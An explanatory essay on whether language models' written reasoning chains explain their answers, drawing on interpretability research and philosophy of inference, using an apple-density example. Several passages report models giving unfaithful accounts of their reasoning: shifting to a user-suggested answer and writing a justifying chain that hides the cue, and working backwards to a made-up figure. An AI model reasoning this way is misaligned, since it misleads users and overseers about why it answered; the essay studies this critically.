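# Explainability of language model reasoning chains and what transparency requires

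## What a reasoning chain is and what it could make visible

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Many current models write out a series of intermediate steps before answering a question. Researchers call this series a chain of thought or a *reasoning chain*, and people commonly read it as the explanation of the answer.

Whether a reasoning chain explains a model's answer depends on what an explanation should show. Some people ask only that a reader can see how the answer follows from the steps. Others also want to know where the starting points of the reasoning came from. The disagreement is partly philosophical and partly technical, so it helps to begin with how language models work.

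### How a model writes

A model's input and output consist of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training gradually adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text, until the network is good at assigning a probability to every token that might come next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

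Each run of the network also computes many numbers, called *activations*, that never appear on the screen. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text being processed. Some of the computation in them is not reflected in the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". Among the activations, they found a pattern representing Texas, a word the model had not written. When they replaced this pattern with the corresponding one for California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

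A written step, by contrast, becomes input for every token after it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Once the model has written that the square of the hypotenuse is 169, it only has to take the square root in the next step and add the three sides in the one after.

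### Prompted chains and reasoning models

The practice took hold with Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Without any training, they put a few worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, steps and an answer, and the largest models of the day copied the pattern. The best of those models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The steps themselves seem to have mattered, because the gain all but disappeared when a model wrote a row of dots in their place or wrote them only after the answer. Wei and colleagues also called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Much of the later dispute concerns that question.

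An instruction such as "let's think step by step" can have the same effect as worked examples. A *reasoning model* needs neither, because its developers have trained it further. According to Millière and Buckner, this further training teaches the model to write a chain before it answers any query. Barez and colleagues mention two ways to teach this, with examples of step-by-step reasoning and with reward signals. When the reward depends only on the final answer, training strengthens whatever chains tend to end in good answers, whether or not they would inform a reader.

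Sometimes the reader does not see the chain itself. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that users of OpenAI's o3, an earlier reasoning model, saw only summaries of the chain written by a model.

### An apple in water

Among the sample chains that Wei and colleagues print is one for the question "Would a pear sink in water?" Later authors kept returning to it, including Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and BlueDot retells it with an apple. Written out in full, a chain for "Would an apple sink in water?" might run as follows, with a round figure for the apple:

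1. The density of an apple is about 0.8 g/cm³.
2. The density of water is 1 g/cm³.
3. An object less dense than water floats.
4. An apple is less dense than water.
5. So the answer is no.

Steps 1 to 3 are *premises*, meaning that later steps rely on them but the chain does not derive them. Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 2, so it is not a premise. *CoTEVer* (2023), which presents a toolkit for checking such chains, divides the pear question in much the same way, with one sub-question for each density and one for what happens to objects less dense than water.

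Readers cannot always tell which steps are premises. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", to the prompt of the triangle problem. A model may copy the 32 from the prompt into its last step, which would then look like the result of an addition.

### Two stages and two demands

Let x stand for the question, together with everything else in the prompt, c for the chain and a for the answer. The model first samples a chain from the distribution p(c | x). It then samples an answer from p(a | x, c). To get the overall probability of an answer, one adds up over all the chains the model might have written:

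p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give essentially this formula and label its factors chain generation and answer generation. They also split the chain into steps s₁, s₂, … , sₙ, so that p(c | x) becomes a product with one factor per step, each conditional on the question and the earlier steps. The user sees none of these probabilities, only one chain and one answer, each a single draw from its distribution.

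We call the weaker demand on a chain *transparency of inference*. In the apple example, it requires that a reader can see that "no" follows from steps 1 to 3 and that the model drew its answer from them. The stronger demand, *transparency of origin*, also requires that the reader can see what led the model to write those steps, including why it used 0.8 rather than 0.7 or 1.1, and why it used densities at all.

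Transparency of inference mostly concerns p(a | x, c), and transparency of origin mostly concerns p(c | x). The division is only approximate because some inference happens inside the chain. Step 4 of the apple chain is part of c, but a reader wants to know whether it follows from the two densities and whether the model derived it from them. More precisely, transparency of origin concerns the factors of p(c | x) that produce premises, and transparency of inference concerns everything downstream of those factors.

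In p(a | x, c), the model's answer depends on the question x as well as the chain c, so the model can answer from the question directly, as Yamaguchi (2026) points out in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*. Yamaguchi tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on the GSM8K problems. It got 50% right with no chain and 89% with its own chains. When Yamaguchi gave it a chain from a different problem each time, it still got 43% right. The model's own chains therefore add 39 points, but the model can also ignore a useless chain and do nearly as well as with no chain. Many models would probably answer "no" to a question as familiar as the apple one even after a chain about the price of apples.

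An answer may be present before the chain begins. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that reads candidate words out of a model's activations. On one question whose answer is Canberra, the tool ranks that word first at the question mark, from layer 25 of 34 onwards, well before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. Activations at the question mark cannot depend on later text, so the chain did not produce this early "Canberra". The result does not show whether the model used it in the final answer or worked the answer out again through the steps it wrote.

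### Where premises come from

Some premises are stated in the prompt. If the user had written "an apple has a density of 0.8 g/cm³; would it sink?", step 1 would restate the prompt, and anyone could check it against the user's words. Lyu and colleagues have their model note the support for each sub-question, which may be part of the original problem ("2 more cars arrive") or outside knowledge ("there are 7 days in a week"). These notes are useful, but the model generates them too.

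Other premises come from a document or a tool that the model consults while it works. *CoTEVer* and Wei and colleagues both give the density of a pear as "about 0.6" g/cm³. In *Search-in-the-Chain* (2023), where the model can query a search engine, the figure is 0.59. The difference doesn't affect whether a pear floats, but a reader can trace a fetched figure to a source outside the model and open that source.

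A model can also recall a premise from training. For example, it has learned from many texts that the density of water is 1 g/cm³, and the figure is now stored in some form in its weights. Usually no single document is the source, so a reader who wants to know where the premise came from has to accept a general answer or investigate the model.

Other premises come from how the problem is framed. Step 3 makes the question one about density. That framing is sensible, but it is a choice, and it brings in assumptions that the chain never mentions, such as that the apple is whole and not waterlogged. A different chain might have started from the fact that people bob for apples at Halloween and reached the same answer without using density. Barez and colleagues remark that chains do not explain why a model takes one path of reasoning over another. This gap is widest for premises that come from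 framing, because a reader cannot look up a framing.

### One text, several histories

The model could have produced the five steps about the apple in different ways. In the simplest case, it recalls both densities, compares them and answers. In another, the prompt contains a cue, such as the user adding "my daughter says apples float". This remark may act on p(c | x) by making chains that end in floating more probable, and the model may then write 0.8 where it could otherwise have written any of several figures. The remark may also act on p(a | x, c) and push the answer towards "no" directly. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) describe models that shift to an answer suggested in the prompt and then write a chain that justifies it without mentioning the suggestion.

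The model may also have already settled on "no" and chosen a density to fit. Any figure below 1 would support that answer, and 0.8 looks plausible. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to find the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and multiply it by 5. The user had suggested that the result was 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and the tracing showed that it got this figure by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the same model reached 0.8 by actually taking the root. The prompts were artificial, and the tracing method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the case shows that this happens but not how often.

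How much could a careful reader tell from the text alone? Possibly nothing, and a little probability theory shows why. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats the chain as a hidden variable between question and answer, and trains a model to sample from p(c | x, a), that is, to write chains with the answer already given. Now imagine a model that works in this order all the time. It picks an answer with probability p(a | x), and then writes a chain from p(c | x, a). By the rules of conditional probability,

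p(a | x) · p(c | x, a) = p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

The right-hand side describes the ordinary order, with the chain first and the answer second. Every pairing of chain and answer is therefore equally likely in either order. For a fixed prompt, a reader cannot tell from any number of apple chains whether the densities led to the answer or followed from it.

A real model that works backwards has no particular reason to match p(c | x, a) exactly, and its misses can show. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) gives an example from a model that was given the correct answer in advance. Its chain closely resembles an ordinary one until the very end, where the correct answer appears as if pasted in. But readers can't rely on such slips, which should become rarer as models write better. Telling the histories apart reliably takes more than reading the chain, such as changing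 the prompt to see whether the 0.8 changes with it, or examining the activations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's *plausibility* is how convincing it is to a reader, and its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches the process that produced the answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that current training favours plausibility. Models learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their replies, and both teach them what a good explanation sounds like. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares reasoning chains to a tutor's explanation to a student, which can be excellent without being a record of how anyone solved the problem.

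The apple chain is plausible however the model reached its answer. If the model recalled the densities and compared them, the chain is also faithful. If the model took its answer from the remark about the daughter, the chain is unfaithful. In that case, a chain reading "the user seems to expect that apples float, so no" would be faithful but would convince few readers. A faithful chain can also be incorrect. A model that misremembered the apple's density as 1.2 and concluded that apples sink could still give a faithful account of its reasoning.

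Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure because it concerns how an explanation relates to the model's process, which nobody can fully observe. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines that process as the complete causal story of how the model gets from input to output, and treats this as an ideal that every method of explanation can only approximate. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates the question of whether the answer depends causally on the chain from the question of whether the chain's wording informs a reader about the factors behind the answer. The word "faithfulness" tends to cover both. A model might depend heavily on its chain but use the words in it differently from the way people do, and then the dependence would be of little help to a reader.

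Authors also differ on how much of the process an explanation has to match. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Those factors would include a cue in the prompt that shaped the premises. Lyu and colleagues have a separate program compute the answer from the chain, so they guarantee faithfulness only for the answer stage. They write that the stage in which the model gets from the question to the chain is "still opaque".

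## When a conclusion follows from premises and when it is drawn because of them

Transparency of inference is the weaker of the two demands, but it still involves two questions. The normative question is whether the premises support the conclusion, which a reader can settle by studying the text of the chain. The causal question is whether the reasoner reached the conclusion because of those premises, which depends on what happened in the person or model that wrote the chain.

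A conclusion can follow from premises without being drawn because of them, and vice versa. Suppose a model takes its answer from the user's remark that apples float, and then writes the five steps about density. The premises support "no", but they are not why the model answered "no". Suppose another model writes that an apple weighs 150 grams and a litre of water 1,000 grams, and concludes that the apple floats because it is lighter. This model does compare the two weights, and it would have answered differently if the apple had weighed 1,500 grams. It reached a true conclusion because of its premises, but the premises do not support it, since the same reasoning would imply that a steel bolt floats and a large pumpkin sinks.

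Philosophers make a similar distinction between reasons for acting. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action, and a *motivating reason* is one that someone acts on. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may act because a few of its politicians have invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Some reasons explain an action but are neither normative nor motivating. A remark in a prompt could explain a model's answer in this way, even if the model never treated it as evidence about apples.

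### Carroll's regress

It is tempting to close the gap between the two parts by writing more down. If a reader doubts that the model used the densities, the model could add a line: "If steps 1 to 4 are true, the answer is no." In 1895 Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, gave a reason to think that this cannot work. His Tortoise asks Achilles to consider three statements from Euclid:

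- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. It might fail to see that Z follows from A, B and C together, so Achilles has to write down D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

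The added statements follow a pattern, where C₁ is Carroll's C and C₂ is his D:

C₁ = if A and B, then Z

Cₙ₊₁ = if A and B and C₁ and … and Cₙ, then Z

Each added premise is true, but after accepting it the Tortoise has still not drawn the conclusion. If every inference needed a further premise to license it, nobody would ever complete an inference. Getting from A and B to Z therefore requires a step other than accepting another premise.

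A language model draws a conclusion by computing each next token from the text so far. A longer reasoning chain gives this computation more text to work on but does not record the computation. Even a chain with no logical gaps therefore leaves out how the model got from one line to the next.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) starts with an example in which he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. Inferring a conclusion takes more than thinking it after the premises, since thoughts follow one another for all sorts of reasons. Boghossian argues that it isn't enough even for the premises to cause the conclusion. He imagines a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun", which regularly causes him to think "Yet there is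 so much suffering in the world". The first thought directly causes the second, but the depressive has not inferred the second from the first.

Boghossian proposes that inference requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the *taking condition*. The thinker may be wrong about the support, so bad inferences still count as inferences. The condition also helps explain two cases. A mathematician should worry on learning that an argument is strong but not valid, while a scientist need not, and the reason seems to be that they took the premises to support the conclusion in different ways. In the second case, Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who doesn't know the proof cannot infer it from them in one step. On Boghossian's account, this is because such a person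 cannot take the axioms to support the theorem.

But "taking" looks like a belief, and a belief that A and B support Z is very close to Carroll's C. If we add it to the premises, the regress starts again. Calling it a background belief instead of a premise would be circular, because the two differ in whether the thinker rests the conclusion on them, which is the notion the account was supposed to explain. Boghossian also considers whether taking could consist in following a rule, but following a rule seems to require another inference, from recognising that the rule's condition applies to concluding what to do. He ends by accepting rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse further.

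Boghossian later became more optimistic in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), where he separates two regresses. One is about how a thinker comes to take premises as support, and the other is about how this state then leads to the conclusion. His answer to the first is that in simple cases a thinker just sees, by intuition, that the conclusion follows. For the second, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The player acts on this general intention without inferring anything.

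Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that automatic processes below the level of the person could not satisfy the taking condition, and concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, allows that the condition may be coherent but argues that it cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. The tennis example arguably helps these critics. If a state can guide behaviour without any inference from its content, perhaps what matters is how the state works, and the thinker need not represent the premises as supporting the conclusion.

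Boghossian argues that a reason for a belief must have helped cause that belief. He therefore rejects the proposal that the rain counts as someone's reason because they would cite it if asked. Citing a reason may be very good evidence that it was the reason, but cannot make it so. The same holds for a model that writes "because its density is 0.8". How good the evidence is depends on how faithful the model's explanations are.

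### Rules that a thinker does not represent

Another way to stop the regress is to deny that a thinker needs to represent the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, suggest that some rules are built into the architecture of a mind. Roughly, a mind has such a rule if, whenever it contains thoughts that fit the rule's "if" part, it produces a thought that fits the "then" part, unless something interferes. For example, a mind with *modus ponens* built in moves from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" without consulting any statement of the rule, so the Tortoise has nothing to add to the list.

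A regular step from one thought to another counts as inferential only if the thoughts have parts that combine somewhat as words do in a sentence, and the step happens because of this structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call such a step a *bare inferential transition*. If the thinker is also disposed to think "p, therefore q", the transition is *rich*. They imagine a logician who argues that modus ponens is invalid but, like everyone else, has the rule built into her thinking. She still makes the bare transition, but she would not endorse it.

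An experiment by Reverberi and colleagues has been cited to show that inference can happen without awareness. People read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then the experimenters flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. The flash made "q" easier to process, but flashing "q" did not make "p" easier to process. If people had merely associated the two ideas, the effect would probably have occurred in both directions, whereas modus ponens only allows inferring "q" from "p".

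The contrast between inference and *association* is central to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account. Someone who plans the next day's breakfast every evening might come to link the thought of eating a banana with the thought of eating something yellow. The first thought then brings up the second, and the step happens to make sense, but logic plays no part in it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest telling the two apart by what can change them. If you learn that bananas are really red and that you were the victim of an elaborate prank, you will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Evidence doesn't change an association in this way. An association weakens through *extinction*, in which one item keeps appearing without the other, or through *counterconditioning*, which attaches an opposite good or bad value to it.

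Boghossian would probably object that this leaves out the person. He wants to explain inference as something people do and are responsible for, and his 2018 paper excludes "machine inferences" because nobody holds machines responsible for their reasoning. He may be right about responsibility, but someone reading the apple chain usually wants to know only whether the model reached "no" by way of what the premises state, and a built-in rule would be enough for that.

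### Holding a belief for a reason

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have their own name for the causal part. The *basing relation* holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. It matters because people can have good reasons that they don't use. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, lists four main accounts of what basing a belief on a reason consists in:

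- The reason causes the belief.
- It seems to the person that the reason is a good one.
- The person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason.
- The person would cite the reason when asked to defend the belief.

The causal account is the most common, but it faces the problem of *deviant causal chains*. In a case that Boghossian borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt has a stain. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Boghossian adds that the taking condition doesn't solve this problem, because the taking also has to cause the conclusion "in the right way".

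Language models could easily produce deviant cases. Suppose a model tends to answer "no" whenever the word "less" appears near the end of its chain. The apple chain contains the line "An apple is less dense than water", so it would cause the answer "no", and a chain without that line might produce a different answer. The premises also support "no", but the model would not have drawn that answer from their content about apples and water.

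*The Epistemic Basing Relation*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several repairs. Kevin McCain requires the reason to be a direct cause of the belief, meaning that changing the reason would change the belief with all other relevant events set aside. This excludes Aline, because the causal pathway runs through spilled coffee. It also means that basing does not carry over from one inference to the next. If Sally infers q from p, and then t from q, her belief in t depends on p but is not based on it. In the apple chain, the answer "no" would then be based on the comparison in step 4, and only that comparison would be based on the densities, so a reader would have to check each link separately.

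Requiring a direct cause does not rule out the deviant case of the model that reacts to "less", since the word may cause the answer directly. John Turri's proposal handles this case better because it requires the causation to manifest a cognitive trait, such as a habit of reasoning by modus ponens. Blake-Turner notes in a survey that defenders of causal accounts have begun to appeal to such dispositions. On this approach, one can tell whether the model drew this answer from these premises only by knowing what it does across many cases.

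A second problem is that a belief can have more than one sufficient cause. The encyclopedia compares this to a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the centre, where either the corner legs or the centre leg alone could hold the table up. Removing the centre leg would leave the table standing, even though that leg was bearing weight. Similarly, a model might both recall that apples float and work it out from the densities.

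Keith Lehrer's case of the superstitious lawyer is harder. Everyone believes that the lawyer's client committed eight murders. The lawyer trusts in cards, and he comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. He recognises that the argument is good, but his feelings about the case would have kept it from convincing him without the cards. Lehrer thinks that the argument gives the lawyer knowledge, so a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it. Marshall Swain tries to keep a causal element by asking whether the argument would have caused the belief if the lawyer had still believed in the client's innocence but the cards had played no part. Alvin Goldman is unconvinced that a lawyer who relies solely on the cards has a justified belief.

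A model that takes its answer from a user's remark and then writes a sound chain is in much the same position as the lawyer. The chain may give the reader a good reason to accept the answer, but Goldman's verdict seems the right one to follow for someone who wants to know how the model reached the answer.

### Do language models infer or associate?

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply the distinction between inference and association to language models. They begin with Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that language models do not think, which assumes that models would be rational if they did. Gottlieb and colleagues reject this premise because a thinker who infers badly is still inferring, and therefore thinking. They conclude that if models had mental states at all, they would probably think only by association.

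The argument has two premises. The first is that a transition between mental states is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not rational considerations, can directly change it. The second is that every transition in a language model can be directly changed only in those two ways. The case for the second premise goes through the ways of changing what a model does.

One way to change a model's transition from one token to another is to continue its original training. To illustrate this method, which they regard as extinction, Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and so writes "furiously" after "sleep". If developers train it further on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will come to write something like "peacefully" instead. Another way is to train the model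 on human ratings. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, with the low score acting as a bad experience. Developers can also change a setting such as temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens. The researchers set this method aside because it does not target any particular transition, as they would set aside the use of an electrode in someone's brain.

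The remaining way is to talk to the model, which Gottlieb and colleagues see as the greatest difficulty for their view. A user can write that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and the model will work out that 4 goes with 9. They grant that this looks like learning, and not much like associative learning, but they deny that it is rational change. They argue that a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if that person believes it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would lie in its weights. Because the weights stay fixed during a conversation, nothing a user types can, on their view, become one of the model's reasons.

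This step is the easiest to resist. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, distinguishes standing beliefs, which people keep in memory, from judgements, which they make at a particular moment, and he describes inference as moving from one judgement to another. The weights may be the right place to look for a model's standing beliefs, but its activations change with every text and could serve as momentary judgements. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts. A person who draws a conclusion and forgets it an hour later has still drawn it, and the same could be true of a model whose weights never change.

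Gottlieb and colleagues' treatment of training is also open to doubt. Training can alter any computation in a network, whether it amounts to a habit or a rule, so the fact that training changes a transition is weak evidence about what kind of transition it was. They set electrodes aside because electrodes would disrupt inferences and associations alike, and the same seems to apply to training. Millière and Buckner warn against the related mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Gottlieb and colleagues say they avoid this mistake, since they allow that models may do much more than predict tokens, but their case that models only associate depends heavily on how people train them.

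Some philosophers would also reject the choice between association and inference. In an earlier work that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, Cameron Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association. He describes lions that learn to hunt giraffes when the giraffes are stuck in a sandy riverbed. When a lioness judges that a new situation resembles the earlier ones, he counts that judgement as an inference. On his view, a model could associate and infer at once.

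The paper does mention more direct evidence from studies in 2023 and 2024, which suggested that networks of this type do not handle variables as a logical rule would require and can combine familiar parts in new ways only to a limited extent. If this is true of current models, they can't make bare inferential transitions. But Gottlieb and colleagues do not base their argument on these studies, which concern earlier models, and experiments are needed to settle whether the findings apply to current ones.

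### What a test would have to detect

A proof checker, a program that verifies whether each step follows from earlier ones, addresses only the normative part. Testing the causal part requires changing a step. Let s₁ be the first step of the apple chain, which gives a density of 0.8, and let s₁′ be the same step with a density of 1.2. A tester would have the model write the rest of the chain from each version and compare p(a | x, s₁) with p(a | x, s₁′). Keeping the old step 4 would spoil the comparison, because the changed chain would then give the apple a density of 1.2 and also state that it is less dense than water.

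If the probabilities differ, the answer depends on the step in some way, but possibly by a deviant route. The answer should also change in the direction the new premise supports. If the apple's density is changed to 1.2, the model should answer that it sinks, and if 0.8 is rewritten as "four fifths", the answer should stay the same. A model might pass both checks by simply associating large numbers with sinking, so the tester could then put the apple with a density of 1.2 into a liquid with a density of 1.5, where it should float again. The more such variations the model gets right, the less plausible it is that it is reacting to single words or figures.

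A case where the answer stays the same is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the chain, or it may have had a second route to the answer. It may also have read "1.2", rejected it as false because apples float, and answered "no" for that reason, which would be a sensible use of the premise. Invented objects avoid some of this ambiguity. Training gives a model no information about whether a "blicket" floats, so if it answers correctly from the stated densities, it probably used them. Rules of inference also apply whatever the subject. Boghossian illustrates this with an inference about "Malament-Hogarth" space-times, which he can make confidently while knowing very little about them.

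Success with blickets shows that a model can draw conclusions from densities, but the model could still have relied on memory for the apple. To find out whether it did, a tester would have to examine the apple case itself and block other ways of reaching the answer. Finding the comparison of densities in the model's activations would not be enough, because information can be present without being used. Millière and Buckner describe a study of grammar in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects. A comparable test for the apple would erase the comparison of densities and check whether the model still answers "no".

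## The case for asking only how the conclusion follows

If a reader can see that apples are less dense than water, and that the answer follows from this, it may seem fussy to ask why the model wrote 0.8. The case for stopping at transparency of inference can be set out in four claims and a conclusion:

1. To explain a piece of reasoning is to give the reasons for its conclusion.
2. A reader can judge a premise on its merits, whatever its source.
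3. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, they support the conclusion.
4. We ask no more than this of people.
5. So a reasoning chain explains an answer well enough if it shows how the answer follows from the premises.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defends something like the first claim. Critics complain that language models cannot explain themselves because they cannot report the activations behind an answer. Choi replies that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a report of activations. People don't describe neurons when they explain a remark either, and Choi thinks they have no better access to how their brains work than models have to their own mechanisms.

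This seems right about much ordinary conversation, but "why?" can also ask for someone's motivating reason. If a job applicant asks a recruiter, "Why did you reject me?", a good case for the rejection doesn't answer the question if the recruiter never opened the CV. Choi's account has trouble with such questions. On that account, a model's explanation is more text, generated with the answer already in context, and it is correct if it is consistent with the facts of the subject. If a model took its answer, "no", from the user's remark about apples, an explanation about densities could therefore still count as correct.

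Defenders of the weaker demand can fix this by requiring that the model actually drew its answer from the reasons it gives, a requirement that transparency of inference already includes. The applicant would then learn that the recruiter really did reject them for lack of experience, and could dispute that reason without learning how the recruiter came to care about experience.

They can also point out that questions about origins can go on indefinitely. If the 0.8 came from a textbook, a reader could ask why the model relied on that textbook, and then where the textbook's author got the figure. Choi remarks that explanations avoid an infinite regress by ending in shared background knowledge. This is a good reason not to demand the complete history of a premise, but a weaker reason not to go one step back and ask, for example, whether the figure came from the prompt.

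### Discovery and justification

The second claim has a long history in the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), Hans Reichenbach separated the *context of discovery*, in which a thinker arrives at an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which the thinker presents the grounds for it. He assigned discovery to psychology and justification to the theory of knowledge. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream is not evidence for the ring, which chemists accepted because it explained, among other things, why replacing any one of the molecule's six hydrogen atoms gives the same compound.

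Reichenbach thought that the theory of knowledge should study a *rational reconstruction* of thinking, a version in which each step has a justification. A good reasoning chain could serve as one. It would not matter whether the figure of 0.8 for an apple's density came from a textbook or a forum post, because anyone can check it by weighing an apple and measuring its volume. But Reichenbach also required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking, so his view gives little support for accepting a chain that differs from how the model reached its answer.

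Later philosophers criticized the distinction. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that discovery has a logic too, since scientists have reasons for proposing a hypothesis before they have reasons for accepting it. For instance, once Kepler knew that Mars moves in an ellipse, he had a reason to propose the same for Jupiter. Thomas Kuhn found the distinction very hard to apply to the way scientists actually come to accept theories. Kathleen Okruhlik objected that scientists choose between rival theories, so if the same prejudice has shaped all the rivals, even a fair comparison will only pick the best of a prejudiced set. A reasoning chain that compares three possible diagnoses has the same weakness if there is a fourth that the model did not generate.

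Paul Hoyningen-Huene concluded that philosophers had conflated several distinctions, but that a modest one survives, between asking how someone came to hold a view and asking whether the view is right. This distinction is enough to show that the ring theory of benzene is not discredited by having come from a dream, but it leaves open whether the way someone came to hold a view can ever bear on whether it is right.

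It often does bear on it, because readers can't always judge a premise on its merits. Someone with no scales and no reference book has only the model's word for the 0.8. Let D be the statement that apples are less dense than water, and let W be the event that the model writes a density below 1. By Bayes' theorem,

P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = (P(W | D) / P(W | not D)) · (P(D) / P(not D))

If the model recalls densities fairly reliably, W is much more probable when D is true, and reading the line should make the reader more confident of D. If the model instead agrees with whatever the user has said and picks a figure to fit, it would write a number below 1 whether or not D is true. P(W | D) / P(W | not D) then equals 1, and the line adds nothing to what the user already believed.

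If a model's densities have nearly always been right, a reader can rely on the next one without knowing where it came from, much as people rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. But a good record is evidence only about similar cases. A model might give excellent densities to users who express no opinion and poor ones to users who do, and someone would have to ask what influences the figures to notice this.

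### True premises and supported conclusions

The third claim is safest where the reasoning is deductive. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when more premises are added, so nothing the chain left out can make the inference invalid. That is why a computer can check a proof without any information about who wrote it.

"Apples float, so apples float" has a true premise and a conclusion that follows, but it gives nobody a reason to believe that apples float. To provide a reason, a chain must also have premises that a reader can accept without first accepting the conclusion. The argument that apples float because they are less dense than water meets this condition, since a reader can look up the density of apples without having any view about what floats.

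Most everyday reasoning is not deductive. "Nearly all apples float, and this is an apple, so it will float" is a good argument until we learn that someone has pushed a dozen steel screws into the apple. The stated evidence alone supports the conclusion, but a further fact can make the conclusion unlikely. Readers want to know what to believe given everything relevant, and a writer who selects the evidence can mislead them without stating anything false. The defender can answer that readers should ask what else is true of this apple, which they can do without knowing why the chain omitted the screws, if they have some idea of what might be missing.

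### What people can say about their own reasons

Much of the support for the claim that we ask no more of people comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often cannot tell what has influenced them. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

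In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pair "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt the answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the intended answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

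People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the moving cord had not.

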